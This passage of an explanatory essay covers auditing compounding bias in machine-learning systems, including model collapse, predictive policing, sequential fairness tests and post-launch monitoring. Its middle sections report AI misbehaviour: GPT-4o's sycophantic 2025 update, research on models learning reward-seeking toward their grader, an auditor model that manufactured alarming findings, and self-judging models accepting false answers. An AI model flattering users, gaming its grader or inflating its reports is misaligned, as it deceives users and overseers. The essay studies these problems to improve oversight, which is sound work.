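| People labelled female, in activities where most were women | 70% | 90% | 97% | 16 |
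| Toxic completions, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13 |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13 |
| Quotation marks per completion, sampling | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | – | 2.5 | 5.7 | 13 |

The gender result supports auditing at launch, because the first model already overshot its data by 20 points. The formula multiplies that by five, which gives 100 points, so the auditor would have known that it offered no protection. But the auditor would have had to check each activity separately. In activities where most people in the data were men, the share labelled male also grew, and in a pooled average that shift could cancel the one toward women.

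Quotation marks, which Taori and Hashimoto counted as a sign of repetitive text, are more troubling because with beam search they increased past the ceiling. The theorem requires δ to cover every way the data might be labelled, but an auditor measures it on one dataset and so can only underestimate it. For example, a model that always picks the likelier label is off by 2 percentage points when 98 percent of the women are nurses but by 49 points when 51 percent are, so measuring δ on the first kind of data would badly understate the error possible on the second.

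Taori and Hashimoto then trained GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its training data and imitated the data more closely. Even with beam search, the final count fell from 5.7 quotation marks to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting text it had not seen. Its perplexity on such text, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 32 to 599.

The ceiling also depends on who supplies the human labels. If people learn from the model, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, their new labels carry some of its bias and no longer correct the data. The auditor must also know what share of the new material came from the model. The ceiling is ten times δ when that share is 90 percent and a hundred times δ when it is 99 percent, but nobody can count exactly how much of the internet's content came from a model.

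### Losing the original data

The ceiling limits the average over many possible histories, but a company sees only one of them. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 training texts are in a minority dialect, and each new model trains only on 10,000 texts written by the previous one. Even if every model learns the dialect's share of its training data exactly, the texts it writes will contain slightly more or less of the dialect by chance, and the next model will learn that new share. The average across histories stays at 10 percent, as in the urn, but the share in any one history drifts, and if it reaches zero, the dialect can't return.

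Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the rare parts of the original data disappear. The best-known reply is that developers usually keep the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the error can stay below a fixed limit over any number of generations if each model's outputs are added to the old data instead of replacing it.

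The reply works for chance errors but not for a bias that pushes the same way every time. If every batch is the same size and nobody deletes anything, batch i makes up 1/i of the data when it is added, so an error in that batch moves the total by only 1/i of the error's size. A chance error therefore adds 1/i² to the variance, and chance errors stay small overall because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. A consistent bias adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows very slowly but has no limit.

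The table applies this to batches of 10,000 texts and 100 rounds of retraining. Chance error is the standard deviation of the dialect's share when the models copy perfectly. The last column shows the total bias if each model also adds a tenth of a point to the bias of its data.

| What each new model learns from | Chance error | Total bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's outputs | 3.0 points | 10.1 points |
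| All data so far, with no new human texts | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| All data so far, with people writing a fifth of each new batch | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

A tiny copying bias poses little risk to a company that keeps its old data, even over a hundred rounds, but if the company discards that data, a bias of a tenth of a point could grow to ten points. No audit in the table of validation studies could have detected a bias of a tenth of a point. For a language model, the sample-size formula gives about four million outputs per group, but the developer can generate these without the wait that studies of reoffending require.

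Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tracked models over many generations in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They found that training on earlier models' outputs can reduce accuracy, group fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the original data were unbiased. Unfairness fell when they chose training batches that better represented the groups.

These results apply to models that copy their own outputs without filtering them. Many systems built in 2026 keep only the outputs that some judge scores highly, which changes the calculation.

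### When users' approval becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from tests, other models or users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

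According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

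The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

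Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

This episode is mostly an argument for testing the right thing before launch, though it is sometimes cited as an argument against testing then. The change was large enough to notice within two days of ordinary use, so a sycophancy test on the day before release might well have caught it. The episode also does not establish compounding, because reactions to earlier versions shaped only one update, and OpenAI rolled it back before reactions to the flattering version could shape another. OpenAI published no measure of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders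 cannot calculate a loop gain from this case.

Users can also select among AI systems without retraining. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes customers who give the next job to whichever agent completed the last one, and platforms that cut off agents that break rules. If flattery wins repeat business, flattering agents will do more of the work even though no individual agent has changed.

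### How a reward enlarges a trait it never mentions

A trait can grow in training because it tends to accompany whatever earns the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this growth with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. Let ω be the factor by which one training update changes that answer's probability. Then

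change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

If a tenth of answers are sycophantic and an update makes each of them 20 percent more likely, the share rises to 12 percent. The covariance is 0.12 − 1 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points. The equation holds whatever the reward was meant to encourage. It has a second term for traits that consist of a model's internal activity, because an update can change how strongly the trait is present when the model gives the same answer.

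Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small open language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, from 10 to 90 percent, and trained the model three times at each setting, for 100 updates each time. They then tested every model on the same 512 questions, each with a wrong suggestion. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones.

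A simplified calculation shows how a habit of following suggestions could grow from a small start. If the suggestions are right half of the time and the model's own arithmetic is right 30 percent of the time, following a suggestion earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. If each update multiplies the odds of following by 1.1, a model that begins by following 1 percent of suggestions follows 2.6 percent after 10 updates, 54 percent after 50 and 99 percent after 100.

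This is compounding in the full sense, with an initial loop gain of about 1.1. Reinforcement learning has the self-reinforcing mechanism that Laufer's urn lacked. It can only strengthen answers that the model already gives, and more common answers have more chances to be rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same pattern as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

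Whether the habit grows or fades depends on the model's other abilities. If its own arithmetic were right 60 percent of the time, following suggestions would lower its reward, and the habit would fade from the same starting rate of 1 percent. An auditor who measured only how often the model followed suggestions would get identical results in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor would also need the average reward for each kind of answer, which a developer can measure before training starts.

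That would establish the direction of the first few updates. Later updates are harder to predict because training also improves the model's arithmetic, and the advantage of following suggestions can shrink or reverse.

### Auditors who share the judge's bias

OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in the test, so adding more users would not have fixed this weakness.

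Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, put this problem into a formula. Suppose a judge decides which changes to a model to keep, and overrates some feature of the answers, such as length or agreeableness. Let λ be the fraction of this bias that the auditor shares. Then, on average,

gain found by the audit − true gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias in the model's favour

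If a system accepts 20 changes, each of which makes the judge overrate it by another half a point, the judge's scores rise by 10 points even though the system hasn't improved. An auditor with a λ of 0.6 would report a gain of 6 points. Testing on new questions wouldn't help, because the error is in the grading.

A different model is not necessarily an independent auditor. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that judged its own work accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same, and judges from other model families accepted the false answers too. Estimating λ requires comparing the auditor with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for sycophancy, since many people like being agreed with.

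The issue is becoming more important as leading developers increasingly use language models to audit new models before release, a trend Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded an auditing model for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they needed to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

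### What studies of self-improving systems test

Chen and colleagues also surveyed how researchers test systems that change themselves over many rounds. They searched a preprint archive up to 17 October 2026 for studies of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's own outputs or evaluations help to improve it, and found 90 in which researchers applied the term to their own system. Most of these studies concern performance rather than fairness, but showing that a bias accumulates takes much the same evidence as showing that gains do.

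| What the study reported | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks never used to select changes | 60% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% |
| Audits of two or more reruns of the whole loop | 22% |
| Audit and development scores for the same rounds | 11% |

Some of these shares are probably too high. A language model did most of the first coding. When a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 disagreements with the first coding. Of the 22 self-described self-improvement studies left in that sample, 45 percent had evaluated on tasks not used for selection and 14 percent had audited two or more reruns.

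Unused tasks matter because keeping the changes that score best can make noise look like progress. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest yet, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Chen and colleagues add 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 and find that the system will accept about four useless changes on average. Its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

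Reruns also matter because training can change the same model in different ways, as Zhong (2026) shows in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong let a small language model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer to questions mostly about itself. All 60 runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, except that half worded the request for a reward differently. Before training, the model always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed feelings, some praised their own answers as complete and well structured, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

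Zhong calls this a toy project, and some of the trained models said yes to almost any question, which makes their claims of feeling less interesting. It is still a clear case of path dependence. An auditor examining the starting model would not have learned which of these versions a given run would produce, and running the loop once would not have shown how much the results varied.

Repeating the loop doesn't by itself show what caused a change. Of the 26 studies that claimed their system had become better at improving itself, only four compared an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure from identical starting points with the same budget. Without that comparison, the procedure and the system it works on change together, so nobody can tell which caused the larger gains. The lender's old records in the previous section had the same flaw.

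### Forecasting the growth of a trait

If a developer could predict which traits training will amplify, one audit before training might be enough. The Price equation cannot make that prediction by itself, because ω compares the model before and after an update, so the equation explains growth that has already happened.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to go further. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning and measures each one. They use it to predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy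 is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and provides that, whatever its users want.

The reasoning is plausible because a trick for one kind of coding problem earns rewards only on those problems, while attention to the grader can earn them on any problem. In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can become dominant even when it is very rare at the start, provided that training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diverse training must be, and the boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. If real training behaved like this, an auditor could use a trait's initial frequency and the training plan to predict whether the trait would take over. But the initial frequency might be far too low to measure by sampling answers.

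Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the grader's preference more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but a growth rate measured in one training run can't be assumed to hold in another.

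Small experiments also suggest that forecasts will work better for broad tendencies than for particular behaviours. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played a game in which a familiar key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. Even when only one in 23 decisions in the original training text switched to the hammer, nine of ten runs of one type learned to switch. When the switch was rarer, training made the models more likely to use the key. How often a model had tried the hammer in a given situation barely predicted whether it would improve there. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its chance of choosing the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because it had learned from other situations.

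That kind of spillover is a problem for my simplified calculation, which, like many toy models, assumes that each habit grows only from its own rewards. No principled theory yet uses agents' training history to predict how they will behave in new settings, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

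Apollo Research now ranks evaluations of current models second to research on how training shapes future ones, because it believes evaluations can't reveal what the next generation will do (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 it called for outside assessors to examine training runs as well as finished models.

Developers have an advantage over parole agencies and police departments when the reward comes from a program or another model. The whole loop then runs inside the company, so before release the company can measure a trait at every stage and repeat the run with different random seeds. Zhong did 60 runs of a small model for 600 steps each, but repeating the training of a leading model even once would be very expensive. When the reward comes from users, the company must either release something to them or guess how they will react.

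## Checking after launch and changing the loop

An organisation that can't test people's reactions before launch can still measure them afterwards. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues argue that designers rarely know enough about people to remove every long-run bias in advance. They propose a monitor, a program that follows a system's decisions and people's responses and updates its estimate of unfairness after each one. The monitor needs no access to the model, so an outside watchdog could run it. *FairMon* (2026), for example, connects a monitoring tool to the EU's database of moderation decisions by large online platforms.

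Laws that require monitoring after launch leave the choice of statistics to the organisation, and the usual statistics don't suit someone who keeps looking.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent false alarm rate for one look at the data. If a fair lender runs the test every month on that month's applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95 percent within five years. If the lender instead tests all the data so far each month, the chance grows more slowly but still grows.

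In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues repeated a fairness test after each new batch of cases until the result was significant. On real datasets, including one on credit defaults, the false alarm rate sometimes exceeded 50 percent.

Making each test stricter than the last can keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5 percent, but the tests are then strictest in the late rounds, when a compounding bias would be largest. If the threshold is 2.5 percent for the first batch and halves with each batch after that, it falls to about 0.005 percent by the tenth. Detecting a given gap then takes about three times as many people as it would at 5 percent.

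### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues recommend a different kind of test. Imagine a bettor who suspects that a lender rejects group 1 too often. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each pair of applicants, one from each group, the bettor chooses a stake λ. The lender then decides, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)

where Y is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. With a stake of 0.2, the first six pairs might go like this:

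| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected | Approved | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Approved | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Approved | Rejected | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Rejected | Rejected | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Rejected | Approved | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the lender is fair, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bettor's average wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. The auditor raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If a bettor who stopped at 20 could get there against a fair lender more than 5 percent of the time, the average wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the auditor looks and however long the test runs.

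Suppose the lender rejects 50 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2. In 300 pairs, the bettor will typically win 90 times, lose 60 times and tie 150 times. The bettor's wealth is then 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the auditor raises the alarm. If the lender rejected half of each group, the bettor would typically win 75 times and lose 75 times, and end with about 0.05.

An auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues set it from earlier results, so it can grow, shrink or switch to the other group, but it never exceeds half the bettor's wealth. Betting can still require large samples. For the two-point gap in the parole example, 42 percent against 40, even a bettor who knew the best stake from the start would need about 7,200 pairs on average, and one who had to learn it would need more.

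An agency that knowingly launches with a two-point gap may want an alarm only if the gap passes five points. The bettor can allow for this by subtracting the five-point tolerance from each result. The test also works when a system starts fair and becomes unfair later, as can happen with feedback. On census data, Chugg and colleagues ran a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. The betting test detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit, and it did better than the ordinary test with stricter thresholds. They prove that the test will eventually detect any gap that opens and stays open, but this guarantee doesn't cover a gap that closes again.

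### Measuring the gap over time

An alarm from this test means that a gap exists. To find out whether it is growing, and whether earlier decisions are responsible, an auditor needs records that link each person's successive decisions. causalfragility-lab's *AIBias*, a free software package that Subir Hait released in 2026, calculates several measures from such records:

- The gap trajectory is the group gap in each round.
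- The cumulative burden is the average of those gaps over the whole period, with extra weight on some rounds if the auditor wishes.
- The retention gap is the difference in approval rates between the groups among people whom the lender approved last time. The recovery gap is the same difference among people whom it rejected last time.
- The amplification index is the retention gap minus the recovery gap. If it isn't zero, the size of the group gap depends on the previous decision.

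Suppose a lender approves half of each group in the first year. After that, it approves 85 percent of previously approved applicants and 15 percent of previously rejected applicants in one group. In the other group, those rates are 83 and 13 percent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 0 points | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

The cumulative burden over five years is 3.0 points. The retention and recovery gaps are both two points, so the amplification index is zero, even though feedback has more than doubled the gap between the groups since the second year. An auditor who relied on the index alone would miss this growth. Hait's formal definition of bias amplification also counts cases where the gap grows and the groups move between approval and rejection at different rates.

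In the same figures, an earlier approval raises the chance of another by 70 percentage points in both groups. The loop gain is therefore 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of any gap carries over to the next year. The lender adds two new points each year, so the gap settles at 2/(1 − 0.7), or 6.7 points. Any agency with linked records could attempt this calculation, but it would probably overstate the gain, because some applicants are creditworthy enough to be approved every year regardless of earlier decisions. Adjusting for income and credit scores can reduce this error. But if earlier loans changed the credit scores, the adjustment also removes part of the feedback.

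The current gap is also hard to estimate when the population keeps changing, because old observations describe people as they used to be. Henzinger and colleagues solve this by assuming that the effect of each recorded event on the group's average is known. If a repayment raises a borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, then 300 repayments and 100 defaults in a group of 1,000 raise the average by 0.2 points. The monitor can add 0.2 to its earlier estimate instead of starting again. This gave precise estimates in simulations of lending and of inspectors choosing between sites.

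The assumption is weaker than those behind the response models in simulation audits, since the monitor observes who repays rather than predicting it. It is reasonable for credit scores, which follow a rule, but nobody has a similar rule for how a curfew changes a parolee's chance of keeping a job.

People looking at a chart of a gap over time are also tempted to pick out the worst month. Doing so requires error margins that hold at all times at once. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from weaker margins that hold only at each separate time.

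### Comparing an updated model with the original

If a lender retrains its model every year and the gap widens, the cause could be the retraining or a change in the applicants. To separate these effects, the lender can keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both versions on the same new cases. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined how reliable this comparison is. For each of ten periods, they measured the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, and subtracted the original model's gap from the updated model's. They then averaged the ten differences.

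In one setting they simulated 2,000 such audits, with 1,250 people in each period, and built nominal 95 percent intervals in two standard ways. Both methods resample the data many times and find the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the resulting estimates. The percentile interval is that range. The basic interval has the same width but flips the range around the original estimate, so if the estimate is 3 and the range runs from 1 to 4, the basic interval runs from 2 to 5.

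The audit reached a verdict only if the whole interval fell on one side of a half-point margin, or inside it. These are the results for gaps in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model identifies:

| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

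Both intervals fell short of their nominal 95 percent coverage. The basic interval produced almost five times as many correct verdicts as the other, but 10 percent of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 4 percent. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were that updating had reduced the disparity by more than half a point. A company free to choose its interval after seeing the data could therefore often turn an inconclusive audit into a favourable one. Ceross and Zhu advise fixing the margin in advance, justifying the method for the specific comparison, and reporting each group's error rates, because a gap can also shrink when one group's treatment gets worse.

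Part of the trouble comes from ignoring the gap's direction. When the true gap is zero, chance pushes the estimate above or below zero, and dropping the sign makes all of these errors positive. In one of the paper's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. With 500 relevant people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the audit measures an average gap of two points in the original model, so it estimates the increase at three points instead of five. Repeating the measurement over ten periods narrows the interval around the wrong number. The percentile interval contained the true increase in only 12 percent of audits, although it correctly indicated some increase in 58 percent. This is a problem when looking for compounding bias, because the audit understates growth in the gap most when the original model was fair.

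The comparison also can't detect feedback that works by changing people's circumstances, because both models score applicants whom the updated model's decisions have already affected. If those decisions damaged one group's credit records, the frozen copy will give that group worse scores too, and much of the harm will cancel out in the comparison. Ceross and Zhu say that measuring such effects requires further assumptions.

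### Which updates preserve an audit's result

Re-auditing every update is slow, so an auditor might prefer to know in advance which updates would leave the audited gap unchanged. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study this question mainly for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. The company tells the auditor what type of model it wants to switch to, such as a random forest in place of a logistic regression. The auditor then uses a sample of the old model's decisions to look for models of the new type whose gap is within some tolerance of the old model's gap. Ajarra and Basu call the set of all such models the prospect class.

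They prove that the number of cases needed to find one suitable model grows with the variety of ways the candidate models can treat the two groups, and with the inverse square of the tolerance. They measure this variety with the SP dimension, which is never greater than the usual measure of how hard the models are to learn, so checking fairness can need less information than reconstructing the model. But if the type of model is so flexible that the usual measure is infinite, no number of cases is enough.

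In experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal justice data and 0.8 points on student data. Errors of that size matter if a company updates often. Even with perfect measurement, ten updates that each move the gap by half a point could add up to five points, unless the auditor compares every version with the original.

Ajarra and Basu consider changes to the model but assume that the population stays the same. Under that assumption, a parole tool that never changes would keep the gap measured in its audit. In reality, the gap could still grow as parolees' records lengthen.

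### Correcting the records

Monitoring a feedback loop doesn't weaken it, even if the monitoring is perfect. For predictive policing, Ensign and colleagues propose changing the data that the software learns from. With two areas, when officers discover a crime, the police leave it out of the data with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the area where it was discovered.

Suppose patrols visit area A on 90 percent of days and area B on 10 percent, and a visit to either finds a crime one time in ten. Over 1,000 days, officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police keep a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves nine of each. More generally, if A gets a share x of the patrols and the true crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the expected numbers of records kept per day are

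A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both growth rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so the records grow in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however unevenly the police patrol. In the urn simulations of the two Oakland areas, the rule brought patrols close to the correct split, whereas previously they had all ended up in one area. The police don't apply the rule to residents' reports.

In this example, the rule discards 82 of 100 records. Ensign and colleagues point out that the police could instead weight each discovery by one divided by the area's share of patrols, as survey statisticians do for groups they have oversampled. A's 90 discoveries then count as 100, and so do B's 10. Weighting also works for any number of areas, whereas the discarding rule balances only two. If three areas with equal crime received 60, 30 and 10 percent of the patrols, the records kept under the discarding rule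 would split 44, 39 and 17 percent.

Both corrections remove the effect of how often officers visit an area, but they assume that officers who visit discover crime at its true rate. If two areas have the same amount of crime, but officers in one stop and search more people and so record 50 percent more of it, that area will get 60 percent of the patrols after correction when it should get half.

Dropping discoveries and relying only on victims' reports would break the loop completely, but the reports have their own bias. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), Americans report 63 percent of robberies to the police but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which showed how often victims in each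 district go to the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on simulated victim reports alone. Its predicted hotspots shifted away from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people report more. This bias can persist without a loop. Correcting it requires local surveys of victims, but the main American crime survey doesn't publish results for individual neighbourhoods.

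### Data from outside the loop

Weighting cannot correct the records of an area that police never visit. One remedy is permanent random exploration, which assigns a small share of patrols, loans or recommendations at random instead of by the model's ranking. Unlike a randomised pilot, it keeps producing evidence as the population changes. *COPF* (2026) uses the recorded probability of each choice to estimate fairness in changing networks while a system is running.

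US tax audits show why random data is useful. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process ignores race. Records of the selected returns can't show whether Black taxpayers owed more undeclared tax or the selection was at fault. But the IRS also checks some returns at random, line by line, and the researchers used nearly 72,000 of these (Stanford HAI, *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*). When they simulated choosing returns by the amount of tax actually underreported, Black taxpayers were selected at a lower rate than others (Brown, NNPA Newswire).

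Data of this quality take a long time to collect. Thomson Reuters' *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study* quotes Thomas Hertz, a co-author of the study, as saying that a full random check takes about 18 hours, compared with an hour and a half for most checks of people claiming the tax credit for low earners. Hertz warned that the IRS could not simply adopt the study's approach in its daily work. That is a good reason not to make every check a full one, but a much weaker reason not to keep a small random sample.

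### Harm before the alarm

People who want systems certified before launch can object that a monitor detects harm only after it has happened. Suppose a risk tool labels about half of the 1,000 people in each of two groups high-risk every year. With a loop gain of one, the gap between the groups' rates grows by one percentage point a year. Even a bettor who always chose the best stake would typically not reach a wealth of 20 until the end of the fourth year. By then, the tool would have given about 100 more high-risk labels to one group than to the other.

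Starting small helps less than one might expect. With 100 people per group, the alarm would typically go off in the tenth year, after about 55 extra labels, because the gap keeps growing while data come in slowly. Monitoring is still far better than not monitoring, since the larger system would produce about 2,100 extra labels if it ran unchecked for 20 years. But switching off the tool doesn't shorten anyone's record or give back a lost job, so the case for fixing the loop before launch is strongest where the harm is hard to reverse.

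### Monitoring data that the loop has shaped

A system's effects can also distort the data used to monitor it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return without extra care, and the hospital gives the flagged patients follow-up appointments that prevent half of those readmissions. Only 30 patients return, so the model appears to be wrong about 70 percent of the patients it flags. A monitor that doesn't account for the appointments may raise a false alarm when they prevent readmissions.

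The same distortion can hide a real decline in accuracy. Feng and colleagues simulated 12 situations in which the model became less accurate, and compared a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment with six that allowed for it. The monitor that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect the decline and sometimes one of the slowest. Its fast detections came partly from the apparent drop in accuracy that began at launch.

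Assigning appointments at random removes the distortion. This sped up detection when the model had become worse for patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the model had become worse for those who didn't, because randomisation left fewer patients without one. The most sensitive of the six approaches checked whether predictions were too confident for any subgroup, given the care that patients received. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones, as long as the ordinary records included everything that influenced the doctors' choices. A hospital can't verify that from the records themselves.

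### Reviewers with too much to review

An alarm also needs someone to investigate it. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, allocated hospital beds and other copies audited the decisions. Patients came in pairs that differed in only one attribute, such as nationality or religion, so any difference in treatment within a pair was bias.

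When the auditors had unlimited capacity, they reviewed all of the biased decisions and caught 82 percent of them. When they could review only one case per turn, they reviewed 66 percent of the biased decisions and caught 86 percent of those. Their judgement was therefore no worse, but they missed 44 percent of all the biased decisions. These percentages come from only 70 biased pairs in total, and human reviewers may tire in ways that a language model doesn't.

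Arslan then reordered the queue so that auditors first reviewed denials and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. With the same capacity, they reviewed 92 percent of the biased decisions. The share they caught also rose from 56 to 79 percent, although that increase could be due to chance.

A queue like this is better at catching blatant cases than compounding bias, because no single file can show that a lender approves one group two percentage points less often. The queue can also create its own feedback loop, like the patrols in Oakland. If reviewers look mainly where they expect bias, they will find it mainly there, and a queue updated with their findings will keep directing them to the same places. Reviewing some randomly chosen cases would leave fewer reviews for the most likely problems, but it would let the organisation estimate how much bias the queue is missing.
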